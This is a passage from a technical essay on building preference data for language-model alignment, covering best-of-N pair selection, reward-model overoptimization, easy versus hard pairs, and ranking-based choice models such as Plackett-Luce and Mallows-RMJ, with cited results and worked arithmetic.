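Let F(y) be the answer's percentile, meaning the share of the base model's answers that are no better than y. For y to come out best, one of the N draws has to be y and each of the other N − 1 has to be worse, which happens with probability F(y)^(N − 1). If there are so many possible answers that repeats hardly ever occur, the ratio of the two probabilities is N × F(y)^(N − 1), and

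r(y) = (N − 1) × ln F(y) + a constant.

A better answer has a higher percentile, and the logarithm rises with the percentile, so the learned scores put all answers in their true order for every N. Pukdee and colleagues prove the same result for a finite list of answers, where the formula is slightly more complicated.

The size of the gaps is another matter. Between an answer at the 90th percentile and one at the 50th, the gap is

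(N − 1) × ln(0.9 / 0.5) = (N − 1) × ln 1.8.

For the same two answers, the score gap is 0.59 at N = 2, 2.35 at N = 5 and 8.8 at N = 16. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better answer would win 64%, 91% and more than 99.9% of comparisons, respectively. When pairs are chosen at random, the score gap can reflect how large a majority prefers an answer, but here it mostly reflects how many candidates the developer generated.

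The formula also spreads the gaps unevenly, because a logarithm changes fastest near zero. Using the worst answer from a second, independent pool as the rejected answer evens them out. The worst of N answers has density proportional to (1 − F)^(N − 1), so the learned score becomes (N − 1) × ln(F / (1 − F)) plus a constant. The next table compares the gaps from the two formulas.

| Percentiles compared | Random rejected answer, N = 2 | Random rejected answer, N = 5 | Worst of N rejected, N = 2 | Worst of N rejected, N = 5 |
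| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99th and 90th | 0.10 | 0.38 | 2.40 | 9.59 |
| 90th and 50th | 0.59 | 2.35 | 2.20 | 8.79 |
| 50th and 10th | 1.61 | 6.44 | 2.20 | 8.79 |

When the rejected answer in each pair is picked at random, the reward model separates average answers from bad ones far more sharply than excellent answers from good ones. This is a drawback for a developer who wants to use the scores to improve an already good model. Using the worst answer as the rejected one removes this weakness.

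In the recipe that developers use, both answers come from the same pool. If the judge is perfect, the better answer in a pair then wins every time the pair appears. Widening the gap between their scores always lowers the loss a little further, so no finite set of scores fits best. Limiting the size of the scores prevents this. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with such a limit, the learned gaps approach those of the independent versions as N grows. The difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/(N − 1) if the rejected answer is a random member of the pool, and exponentially if it is the worst one.

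With a perfect judge and unlimited data, a large pool does no lasting damage to a reward model's ranking. But real datasets are limited, and those built from a large pool leave out some comparisons.

### Wider gaps, fewer links

A reward model trained on limited data gets every score slightly wrong. When two answers are far apart in quality, only a large error puts them in the wrong order, so the wider gaps between paired answers from a big pool make the ranking easier to learn. But the pairs also become more alike, since nearly every pair matches one of the very best answers against one of the very worst.

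The table shows how often two particular pairs would appear in best-against-worst data if there were ten equally likely answers, ranked from best to worst. The frequencies are calculated from the probabilities that Pukdee and colleagues derive.

| Pool size N | Best answer with worst answer | Fifth answer with sixth answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 9.7% | 0.14% |
| 8 | 31% | 0.0003% |
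| 16 | 66% | practically never |

At N = 2, all pairs are equally common, but at N = 8 a developer would need about 400,000 records to see one direct comparison of the two middle answers. A reward model trained on fewer records can only order those two answers using features they share with other answers.

Pukdee and colleagues measure this loss with a quantity called connectivity. It is low if two different reward models could make nearly the same predictions for the training pairs and very different ones for the pairs that matter later. As N grows, pairs with a random rejected answer come to form a star, in which the best answer is compared with each of the others. Best-against-worst pairs shrink to a single link. In the bound that Pukdee and colleagues prove for the variant with an independent random rejected answer, the error term is proportional to

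1 / (N² × connectivity).

The N² comes from the wider gaps and favours large pools, while falling connectivity favours small ones. The paper describes connectivity as exponentially small in N, but its proof doesn't fully establish that for this variant, because the lower bound shrinks exponentially while the upper bound includes a term that doesn't depend on N. The constant term makes sense for a star, which still links every answer to the best one.

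One experiment tested the trade-off on artificial data with 16 possible answers of known quality. With few records, larger pools gave more accurate reward models. From 8,192 records upward, reward models trained on pairs from pools of two were at least as accurate as those trained on pairs from any larger pool. At 131,072 records, they were up to ten percentage points more accurate than those from pools of eight. The experiment had no scoring errors, so larger pools can reduce accuracy even when every score is correct.

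The results were different with real text. Pukdee and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate answers to UltraFeedback prompts, and defined quality in both training and testing by the scores of a strong public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. Larger pools again helped when there were few records, and best-against-worst pairs helped more than pairs with a random rejected answer. With many records the advantage disappeared, but small pools never overtook large ones. They suggest that the test pairs were less evenly spread over all possible comparisons than in the artificial data, so the missing links may have mattered less.

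A small pool could still be cheaper. In the UltraFeedback experiment, 2,048 records with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 records with N = 2, but required 32,768 generated answers instead of 16,384. If a human has to judge every record, the larger pools are cheaper because they need only a quarter as many judgments. The smaller pools are cheaper if a model does the judging and generation is the main expense.

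A developer can also change which answers go into the pool. The formulas depend on percentiles, so the gap between two answers grows with the number of answers between them. In an experiment with 512 records and N = 4, Pukdee and colleagues varied how often answers from different parts of the score range entered the pool. On a safety dataset, extra low-scoring answers improved accuracy and extra high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. They attribute this to the many mediocre answers that then separated harmful replies from acceptable ones. On grade-school mathematics, extra high-scoring answers also reduced accuracy, because the useful distinction was between correct answers and plausible wrong ones, and the extra answers didn't fall between the two.

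These experiments measure a reward model's accuracy and never train a language model on its scores. They don't contradict the decline Xiao and colleagues found, because that decline occurred in tuned language models and began only after N = 20. Whether missing middle comparisons caused it remains untested.

### When the best answer is the most overrated

A real judge makes mistakes. If an answer's score is its true quality plus an error, the highest-scoring answer in a large pool probably has both high quality and an error in its favor. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this effect, which statisticians have long known as the optimizer's curse. The paper is about loops that repeatedly pick the candidate with the highest measured score, but the same arithmetic applies to picking answers.

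Suppose that quality and scoring errors are both normally distributed, and that a fraction h of the variance in scores comes from real differences in quality. On average, the same fraction of the top-scoring answer's lead over the mean is real, and the rest is error. With h = 0.5, the top-scoring answer out of 5 averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, of which 0.58 is real. The top-scoring answer out of 400 averages 2.97 above, of which 1.48 is real. The top-scoring answer from the larger pool is therefore better on average, but its score also overstates its quality by more.

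Errors of this kind are a good reason to use more than two candidates. With h = 0.5 and the average score gap for each pool size, the chosen answer is actually better than the rejected one 79% of the time at N = 2, 95% at N = 5 and 99.6% at N = 20.

Large pools backfire when errors among the extreme scores are worse than errors elsewhere. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies this for best-of-N selection, where a developer generates N answers and delivers the one with the highest score. The same step picks the chosen answer in a training pair. The winner comes from the top 1% of the score distribution about 5% of the time with 5 candidates and about 47% of the time with 64. If a reward model has a serious fault in its top 1%, a developer would therefore hardly notice it with small pools but couldn't avoid it with large ones.

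Gui and colleagues prove what happens to the selected answer's true quality as N grows, assuming that quality has a lower and an upper limit.

| Type of scoring error | True quality of the selected answer as N grows |
| --- | --- |
| Normal | Rises towards the best possible |
| Laplace (large errors more common than in a normal distribution) | Rises to a plateau |
| Heavy-tailed (huge errors occur now and then) | Eventually returns to the average of all answers |
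| Normal, but most variable for poor answers | Can fall below that average |

With heavy-tailed errors, an extreme score nearly always results from a freak error, so it carries almost no information about the answer. The last row is less obvious, but an example helps explain it. Half of a model's answers are good, with a quality of 1, and the reward model scores them with a standard error of 1. The other half are bad, with a quality of 0 and a standard error of 2. If the reward model compares a random good answer with a random bad one, it scores the good one higher 67% of the time. But 6.7% of bad answers score above 3, compared with 2.3% of good ones, so three quarters of the answers scoring above 3 are bad. Among answers scoring above 5, more than 99% are bad.

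In this example, almost all the lowest-scoring answers are also bad. Pairing the best-scoring answer with the worst-scoring one from a pool of several hundred would usually match two bad answers, and only the errors would decide which was chosen. This problem is hard to detect from the reward model's average accuracy. In one simulation by Gui and colleagues where selection failed, the scores still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

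In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured the effect on real tasks whose answers a program could check. They generated up to 512 answers per question with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and picked the one that an OpenAssistant reward model scored highest.

| Benchmark | Highest accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
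| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

Their explanation is that the reward model was trained on typical answers, and a large pool contains unusual ones that it overrates. To test this, they lowered the score of any answer that looked unusual. Accuracy on GSM8K with 512 candidates rose to 81.1%, higher than the reward model alone achieved with any number of candidates. On BigBench-Hard, picking the most typical answer without using the reward model gave 22.1%, against 1.7% for picking the answer the reward model scored highest.

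Gui and colleagues found such failures to be much rarer. In one test, they used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 256 answers to each question in GSM8K and MATH-500, then scored them with four reward models. None showed a statistically reliable decline when given both the question and the answer. When given only the answer, one reward model failed on MATH-500, where accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was six percentage points lower by N = 256. In public data covering five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt, every reliable decline they found involved writing code.

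Since the two papers share two benchmarks, the difference probably comes from the reward models and the models that wrote the answers. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) supports that view, because its weaker evaluator picked the wrong answer more often as pools grew from 16 to 64, while a stronger one continued to benefit. Results from a pool of 32 also can't rule out problems at N = 400, and Gui and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for finite pools in general.

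Overrated best answers are unlikely to be the main cause of the decline that Xiao and colleagues observed. Their remedy changes only the rejected answer and still trains on the best of all N answers, so it would have kept that problem. Scoring errors could also affect the choice of rejected answer, since the lowest scorer in a large pool may be a decent answer that was scored too low, but the studies of best-of-N selection measure only the top of the pool.

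### Do easy or hard pairs train better?

Results on pairs with wide score gaps seem to conflict. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (ICLR 2026), Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues call a pair easy if its two answers differ widely in reward. They assumed a perfect reward model so that they could vary difficulty without also varying the number of labelling mistakes. Easy pairs gave better results in reward modelling, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, particularly for smaller models. The advantage persisted when they added noise to the rewards. Training on only the easiest 20% of the data often matched or beat training on all of it.

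Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, also found that keeping only pairs with large, consistent reward differences improved both reward models and DPO. *Less is More* (2025) selects DPO pairs with large margins and combines several estimates of each margin so that one reward model's errors have less effect.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, removed difficult pairs, which they identified by a high loss on held-out data. This improved DPO for all four models and both datasets they tested. They argue that some pairs are too hard for a given model to learn from. Mislabelled pairs probably also explain part of the improvement, because it was larger on the dataset known to contain them.

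By contrast, *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends pairs with small gaps and trains on only a tenth of each dataset. It uses the implicit gap, calculated from how much more probable DPO has made each answer relative to the base model, rather than the gap between a separate reward model's scores. A small implicit gap means the model hasn't yet learned to separate the two answers.

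A pair can have a wide gap by one measure and a narrow gap by the other. Suppose a reward model clearly prefers a warm reply to a blunt one, but the model in training has so far made neither more probable than the base model did. By the reward gap, this pair is easy and its label is trustworthy, but by the implicit gap it is hard and the model still has a lot to learn from it. Huang, Wu and colleagues show in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?* that the two measures often contradict each other on the same data. They propose using both and measuring how far the model's implicit gap still is from the gap it should have.

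*Hard Examples Are All You Need* uses "hard" in a different sense. It reports that GRPO gains most from the hardest examples, meaning questions that the base model usually gets wrong. These needn't involve two answers of similar quality.

Xiao and colleagues measure the gap with a reward model, as the studies that favour easy pairs generally do, and they also found that narrow pairs train worse. Their results differ only for the widest gaps, which most preference datasets don't reach. UltraFeedback, for instance, has four answers per prompt, and the best and worst of four are about 2.1 standard deviations apart on average. If pairs consisted of two random answers with normally distributed scores, the widest fifth of them would have an average gap of 2.5 standard deviations, which the usual recipe produces with six answers. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, performance fell only when the gap exceeded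 3.7 standard deviations. The evidence suggests that wider gaps help up to a point, which the usual recipe passes somewhere above N = 20.

A very wide gap may also reflect the prompt more than the answers. In *R.I.P.*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues assume that poor prompts produce answers that are often bad and vary a lot in quality. They filter out such prompts using the quality of the rejected answer and the size of the gap, and report large gains. A developer who kept only the pairs with the widest gaps could end up collecting the prompts that this method removes.

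Studies still disagree about the value of narrow-margin pairs late in training. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) first trains a model on wide-margin pairs to learn which strategy suits a problem, then mainly on pairs with a margin below 0.15 to learn to carry out that strategy better. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that presenting easy pairs before difficult ones made little difference, and that nearly all the benefit came from leaving out the difficult ones.

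## When do more options per question improve the data?

Training on only the best and worst of five answers discards the chooser's opinion of the other three. Someone who has already read a long prompt could pick from all five answers, or rank them, with much less effort than judging several separate pairs. If the softmax model describes the choices correctly, this extra information makes the learned scores more accurate, by a large amount for rankings but a small amount for single picks.

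### What a larger set is worth

Picking the best of five replies implies four pairwise results, and ranking all five implies ten. These counts overstate the gain, because results from one judgment overlap. Suppose the replies are about equally good and the developer draws each set at random from a shared pool. Under the softmax model, one pick from n replies improves the estimated score gaps as much as 2(n − 1)/n separate pairwise comparisons would.

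In the usual model of a ranking, Plackett-Luce, the chooser picks the best reply, then the best of those left, and so on, and each pick is a softmax choice. Under this model, a full ranking of n replies is worth 2 × (n − H) pairwise comparisons, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

| Set size n | Pairs that one pick is worth | Pairs that one full ranking is worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
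| 10 | 1.8 | 14.1 |

Picking the best reply from a list never gives as much information as two pairwise comparisons, however long the list, because a reply that loses to the best of many may still be nearly as good. The added information may not even justify the extra reading time. If the prompt takes as long to read as c replies, and reading one reply takes one unit of time, a pair takes c + 2 units and a set of five takes c + 5. Picking the best of five then gives more information per minute than comparing a pair only if c is above 3. Ranking all five gives more information than five pairwise comparisons and takes at most 2.5 times as much reading as one pair, which leaves plenty of time to order them.

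*PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion about finding the best option in a pool of N. A developer who sees only the winner of each set needs on the order of (N/ε²) × ln(1/δ) queries to find an option within ε of the best with probability 1 − δ, whether each set has two options or many. The developer needs fewer queries if the chooser ranks the top few options in each set. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) gives a bound on the queries needed to rank the whole pool, and this bound shrinks in proportion to the number of top places the chooser ranks.

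These methods rely on the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). A pool of 100 answers contains about 75 million sets of five, and 100 scores can describe the choices from all of them only if IIA holds.

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) compared ranking options with picking the best one in simulated driving and spacecraft landing, using 25 queries per run. Ranking three options was as effective for learning the reward function as picking the best of five.

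### Guarantees that got worse with longer lists

For some years, theory about RLHF failed to show any such benefit. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assumed that a labeler ranks n answers to each prompt according to the Plackett-Luce model. They also assumed that an answer's true score is a weighted sum of d known features, so that training only has to find the weights. With m rankings, their bound on the error in those weights is roughly proportional to

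n² × √(d/m).

Going from pairs to sets of four would therefore require 16 times as many rankings to keep the same guarantee. But the bound only limits how large the error can be, so a higher bound doesn't necessarily mean a larger error. Zhu and colleagues say the dependence on n is probably an artefact of their proof. For a version that splits each ranking into pairs, they proved a bound without the factor n², though it still doesn't improve as n grows. They were mainly interested in short lists, and cite advice to ask people about no more than seven options.

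Their dataset is also fixed in advance, so an answer that appears in few comparisons can get a high score by luck, and a model that picks the highest-scoring answer may then pick that one. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four answers where this lowers the expected true score by at least 0.1, no matter how many records there are. They address this by reducing the scores of answers that the data covers poorly. A developer who can decide which answers to show next can instead collect the missing comparisons.

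### Choosing the set to rank

Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, take that approach and obtain a guarantee that improves with the size of the set. They keep the assumptions about features and rankings. Their algorithm, M-AUPO, repeats these steps for T rounds:

1. It draws a prompt, for which a pool of N answers is available.
2. It starts a set with the two answers whose comparison would be most informative. A comparison is informative if earlier rankings say little about the difference between the answers' features and if the current scores predict a close result.
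3. It adds the answer that most increases the set's average uncertainty, and repeats this until the set reaches its maximum size or every further addition would lower the average.
4. A labeler ranks the whole set.
5. It adjusts the feature weights slightly for each choice in the ranking and updates its record of what remains uncertain.

After the last round, the learned policy gives the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. Lee and colleagues measure how far that answer's true score falls short of the best available, averaged over prompts. Apart from logarithmic factors, the main term of their bound is

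(d/T) × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … + 1/n_T),

where n₁ is the size of the set in the first round, and so on. If every set has size n, this simplifies to d / √(nT). Sets of eight then halve the bound compared with pairs, or reach the same bound with a quarter of the queries.

The improvement comes from the selection rule. T rounds can remove at most about d times a logarithm of T in total uncertainty. A set of n answers removes roughly n times its average uncertainty, and under the rule, a larger set's average is never lower than that of the pair it started from. The average must therefore fall faster from round to round when the sets are larger.

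Lee and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall below the order of d / (n√T). They describe this as matching their upper bound when all sets have the maximum size, but the two formulas differ by a factor of √n. The table above suggests that the upper bound is closer to the truth, because the value of a ranking grows roughly in proportion to n, not n².

The bound has a second term that shrinks faster than the first as T grows but is very large when T is small. In the version of M-AUPO that splits rankings into pairs, this term is d²/T multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the possible size of the feature weights. In the paper's simulation, with five features and 200 rounds, it is about 50 even without the hidden constants, while the largest possible shortfall is 2. At that scale, the evidence for larger sets therefore comes from the experiments, not the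 theorem.

In that simulation, each prompt had 100 possible answers, and the shortfall shrank as the maximum set size rose from 2 to 10. Lee and colleagues also compared M-AUPO with other ways of choosing what to show. The table gives the final shortfalls, with sets of up to five in the simulation and up to three on two collections of real questions, TREC-DL and NECTAR. The simulation figures are for the version that fits whole rankings, and the real-data figures are for the one that splits them.

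| What the labeler saw | Simulation | TREC-DL | NECTAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs: the current best answer and a random one | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Random sets | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Sets chosen by M-AUPO | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Random sets of five clearly beat these pairs in the simulation, but random sets of three barely helped on TREC-DL and made no difference on NECTAR. The choice of answers mattered about as much as their number.

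The true scores came from a known formula in the simulation and from a reward model built on Mistral-7B for the real questions. No people ranked the options in these experiments, so each ranking reflects one set of scores shared by every labeler, as the theory assumes.

### Ranked choices in place of DPO pairs

M-AUPO learns feature weights and doesn't tune a language model. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) use larger sets to tune language models with Ranked Choice Preference Optimization. This method keeps DPO's score but replaces the Bradley-Terry formula with a model of choices from larger sets. They test two such choice models.

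The softmax model is one way to train on choices among several answers. When only the best answer is chosen, the loss is the cross-entropy of picking it from the whole set. For a top-2 ranking of five answers, the loss is the sum of the loss for picking the winner from all five and the loss for picking the runner-up from the remaining four. With two answers, the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO.

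The other, Mallows-RMJ, uses only the order of the answers. It assumes a central ranking and a number φ between 0 and 1. Among the answers shown, each step down that ranking multiplies the chance of being chosen by φ. If φ is 0.5, the better of two answers wins 67% of the time, whether it is slightly better or far better. In a set of three, the chances are 57%, 29% and 14%. The odds between the best and worst answers are 4 to 1 in that set but 2 to 1 when only those two are shown, so this model doesn't satisfy IIA.

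In practice, Tang and Feng replace the strict order with a smooth approximation, which also limits the influence of surprising records. Suppose the tuned model scores a rejected answer 3 points above the chosen one. DPO pushes the two scores with a strength of 0.95, close to its maximum of 1. The Mallows-RMJ loss pushes with a strength of 0.05, against its maximum of 0.25 for answers with equal scores. A mistaken record therefore does much less damage. The loss also uses the language model's certainty about its wording as a stand-in for φ, giving more weight to prompts on which the model is more certain.

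Tang and Feng generated five answers to each of about 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts, using the model they were about to tune, and ranked them with a Skywork reward model. The pairwise methods trained on the best and worst answers, while the new methods used either the winner of all five or the top two in order, so both formats needed the same amount of generation and scoring. The table gives win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems. SimPO is a pairwise method that scores an answer by its average log probability per token.

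| Training method | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1-mini as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini as judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.8% | 24.4% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| DPO, pairs | 41.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% | 25.9% |
| SimPO, pairs | 44.2% | 38.8% | 33.5% | 27.2% |
| Mallows-RMJ, pairs | 39.3% | 48.7% | 36.5% | 27.4% |
| Softmax, best of five | 41.3% | 48.1% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
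| Mallows-RMJ, best of five | 39.2% | 51.2% | 36.3% | 25.4% |
| Softmax, top two of five | 40.1% | 47.7% | 35.8% | 24.9% |
| Mallows-RMJ, top two of five | 42.0% | 53.0% | 37.2% | 25.8% |

Tang and Feng's conclusion that their method consistently outperforms the baselines is too strong. With the softmax model, going from pairs to the best of five raised the raw AlpacaEval win rate by almost eight points but left the length-corrected rate unchanged, so most of the gain probably came from longer answers. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the advantage of larger sets on Arena-Hard disappeared, and the best result came from Mallows-RMJ trained on pairs. Changing the choice model while keeping the same pairs also raised the raw win rate more (8.5 points) than moving from pairs to top-2 rankings within Mallows-RMJ (4.3 points).

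Results on the other two models were similarly mixed. On Gemma-2-9B-it, top-2 Mallows-RMJ had a higher raw AlpacaEval win rate than DPO (59.8% against 56.1%) but a lower length-corrected one (55.6% against 58.0%). On Mistral-7B-Instruct, it beat both DPO and SimPO on AlpacaEval, with a length-corrected win rate of 29.6% against SimPO's 26.3%, but SimPO scored higher on Arena-Hard (19.3% against 16.9%).

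Longer rankings didn't keep helping. With Mallows-RMJ and sets of five answers, the raw AlpacaEval win rate was 51.2% for the winner alone, 53.0% for the top two, 52.6% for the top three and 51.1% for the top four, which amounts to a full ranking. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so these differences could be due to chance. Tang and Feng suggest that the order of weaker answers is harder to judge and adds noise. The Plackett-Luce theory doesn't account for this because it assumes the same scores govern every position in a ranking.

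The clearest benefit was that Top-2 Mallows-RMJ roughly matched fully trained DPO on AlpacaEval after training on about 40% of the prompts. Training on all the prompts took 3.5 hours, compared with 1.5 hours for pairs.

### Why one judge cannot produce the reversal

The Skywork model's rankings don't contain the disagreement that causes the reversal. If it scores a warm reply at 5 and a blunt one at 3, adding a near-duplicate of the warm reply that scores 4.9 leaves the warm reply first and the blunt one last. In the two-group population, the same addition would split the warm group's choices between the two warm replies.

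A single reward model may score warm replies higher for some prompts and blunt replies higher for others. But its scores depend only on the prompt and the answer, and the model being tuned has access to both. In the Oppenheimer experiment, the choice also depended on an instruction that the reward model was never given. Tang and Feng's results therefore can't show whether their method would preserve a majority's preference among people who disagree.

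The type of feedback also matters for such people. The next table shows what the softmax model would learn from the two-group population, in which 60% prefer warm replies, if it had unlimited data and one score for each kind of reply. Each person ranks replies of their preferred kind first and orders replies of the same kind at random. The warm kind's score should be 0.41 higher than the other kind's.

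| Replies in every query | Fitted warm lead, best only | Fitted warm lead, top two | Fitted warm lead, full ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 warm, 1 blunt | −0.29 | +0.69 | +0.69 |
| 2 warm, 2 blunt | +0.41 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| 4 warm, 1 blunt | −0.98 | −0.17 | +1.01 |
| 1 warm, 4 blunt | +1.79 | +1.02 | −0.08 |

A full ranking changes the direction of the error. Suppose there are four warm replies and one blunt reply. Someone who likes warmth picks a warm reply over the blunt one four times, while someone who likes bluntness picks the blunt one once and then has only warm replies left. The softmax model counts each of these choices separately, which raises its estimate of how much people prefer the kind with more replies. This helps keep the majority's preference ahead when the base model already favours the popular kind, but it can put the minority's preference ahead when most of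 the replies are the kind the minority likes.

Mallows-RMJ doesn't solve the problem, even though it doesn't assume IIA. In its smoothed form, with one score for each kind, the warm kind gets the lower score whenever warm replies make up a larger share of the set than of first choices. This is the same condition as for single picks under the softmax model, and it also applies to top-2 rankings.

M-AUPO might avoid some of the error by accident. If the features record only whether a reply is warm or blunt, the version that splits rankings picks two replies of each kind for a set of four, because that mix has the highest average uncertainty. As the table shows, balanced sets keep the right order. Real features also distinguish replies of the same kind, so the sets may not be balanced. In either case, the guarantee doesn't cover people with conflicting preferences.

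More options therefore improve the data when everyone applies the same standard and makes independent mistakes about individual replies, because larger sets then reduce random error, especially if people rank the replies. If people differ in which kinds of reply they like, larger sets can add an error that more data won't remove. Asking people to pick a single reply is the riskiest format when the base model already favours the kind of reply the majority likes. A scoring model that rates each reply separately most clearly meets the conditions for larger sets. A language model that reads the whole list at once may not, as the tests on Jev suggest.

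## How should choices among several answers be collected and fitted?

A developer who shows people more than two answers should ask them to rank the answers, or at least to mark the best and the worst, and then split each person's judgments into pairs. In the two-group model, this keeps the majority's preference ahead. Splitting a single pick into pairs doesn't, because the pick doesn't show how the person ranks the answers they didn't pick. Developers who have already collected single picks can correct the fitted scores if they know which answers people consider similar.

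### What current datasets record

Tang and Feng note that, for InstructGPT, OpenAI converted each labeler's ranking into every pair it implied, so four answers gave 6 pairs and nine gave 36. Most later methods use less of each labeler's response. *GroupDPO* (2026) criticises the usual practice of training on one preferred and one rejected answer per prompt, and reports better benchmark results from training on a whole group of answers.

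*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a recent Meta dataset of human choices from longer lists. It contains 233,319 comparisons made by 3,603 people from five countries. In each comparison, a person picks one of four answers. Zhang and colleagues say developers usually show at most four. Each conversation has two to four turns, with a new pick at each turn. A pick doesn't rank the other three answers, but 44% of picks come with a written reason.

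| Dataset | Answers per query | What the chooser provides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InstructGPT | 4 to 9 | A full ranking |
| HH-RLHF | 2 | One choice |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | A rating of each answer |
| Community Alignment | 4 | One choice, often with a reason |

In *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) note that comparisons are easier to collect than absolute ratings but carry less information. Ratings also avoid splitting the vote, because someone who likes warmth can give two warm replies full marks. On a scale from 0 to 1, warm replies would average 0.6 and blunt ones 0.4 in the 60–40 population, regardless of which other replies were shown. Vote splitting returns if the developer keeps only the top-rated answer from each set and fits a softmax model to those choices.

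### Splitting a response into pairs

Xu and colleagues suggest that a developer could convert a choice from a longer list into several pairwise choices. They offer this as a heuristic, warn that it may have other flaws, and don't test it. The simplest version records that the chosen answer beat each of the others. The results below are derived from the two-group model, not from experiments.

The Oppenheimer queries each have three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer, and 70% of picks go to GPT-4. Out of 100 picks, the 70 for GPT-4 each count as one win over the GPT-3.5 answer, and the 30 for GPT-3.5 each count as three wins over GPT-4 answers. GPT-4 therefore wins 70 of the 160 cross-model pairs, or 43.75%, and a Bradley-Terry model puts it 0.25 behind GPT-3.5. The softmax model gave exactly the same gap when fitted to the original picks.

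If everyone sees the same set, splitting the picks into pairs doesn't change the fitted scores, whatever the population is like. Answer i wins P(i) / (P(i) + P(j)) of the recorded pairs between i and j, and the Bradley-Terry model fits these win rates perfectly with the same scores that the softmax model learns from the picks.

When the base model generates varying sets, the scores can differ slightly, but the threshold stays where it was. Warm replies win most of the cross-kind pairs only if

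p × (average number of blunt replies in a mixed set) > (1 − p) × (average number of warm replies in a mixed set).

This rearranges to p > F, the condition found earlier for single picks. Keeping only one random loser per query doesn't help either. In the Oppenheimer example, GPT-4 would still win 43.75% of the cross-model pairs.

The split fails because someone who picks one GPT-4 answer also prefers the other two to the GPT-3.5 answer, but the record omits this preference. A fuller response would include it. The table compares several ways of responding to the same four answers, assuming that people order answers from the same model at random.

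| What the chooser provides | Pairs per query | GPT-4's share of cross-model pairs | Fitted lead of GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The best answer | 3 | 43.75% | −0.25 |
| The top two, in order | 5 | 61% | +0.44 |
| The best and the worst | 5 | 70% | +0.85 |
| A full ranking | 6 | 70% | +0.85 |

The result for full rankings holds well beyond the two-group model. If people sort answers by how much they like them, whether i comes above j doesn't depend on the rest of the list, so the pairs from a ranking match the answers the same people would give to separate pairwise questions. Fitting Plackett-Luce to these rankings would bring back an error, as the earlier table for full rankings showed, so splitting them into pairs is safer when people disagree. By this reasoning, the long lists used for InstructGPT wouldn't have caused a two-group reversal.

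Marking the best and worst answers takes only two clicks. In a mixed set of n answers, this decides n − 1 of the pairs with one answer of each kind, all in favour of the kind the person prefers. If the majority is a share p of people, its preferred kind therefore wins a share p of the decided pairs for every n. This holds exactly only if people prefer every answer of their own kind to every answer of the other kind. Full rankings don't need that assumption, but they take longer, and people may order the weaker answers carelessly.

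Pairs from one ranking are also not independent. Eight hundred rankings of the Oppenheimer answers would yield 2,400 cross-model pairs, but the three from each query would always agree in the two-group model. The standard error of GPT-4's share is therefore 1.6 percentage points, the same as for 800 votes, rather than the 0.9 points expected from 2,400 independent votes. A developer who treats every pair as a separate vote will be too confident in close results.

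Xu and colleagues' warning about other flaws also applies to rankings. Splitting a ranking into pairs gives the same win rates as asking about each pair separately, so the scores still depend on which other answers the developer compares, as in the earlier example where B overtook A.

### Changing which answers people see

Some products can't collect rankings. For example, a customer service agent who sends one of four suggested messages has no reason to judge the other three. The developer can instead change what the agent sees.

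The simplest change is to generate four answers but show only two, drawn at random before anyone chooses. This avoids the reversal in the two-group model, but many pairs contain two answers of the same kind. If the base model writes warm replies 80% of the time, 32% of random pairs contain both kinds, compared with 59% of sets of four. Collecting 800 queries with both kinds would take about 2,500 pairs or 1,360 sets of four.

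Balancing the kinds of answers in a set also avoids the reversal, without reducing the number of answers. Four answers can balance two attributes at once, such as length and tone, with a short warm reply, a long warm one, a short blunt one and a long blunt one. But a set balanced for tone may still contain three answers that take the same side on a political question.

Zhang and colleagues get closer to balance without first identifying which attributes divide people. They use negatively correlated sampling, in which they prompt one model to write four responses that represent diverse values. With ordinary sampling, 15% of sets of four contained at least one answer expressing traditional values, and 30% contained at least one expressing survival values, which stress economic and physical security. With negatively correlated sampling, these figures rose to 60% and 53%.

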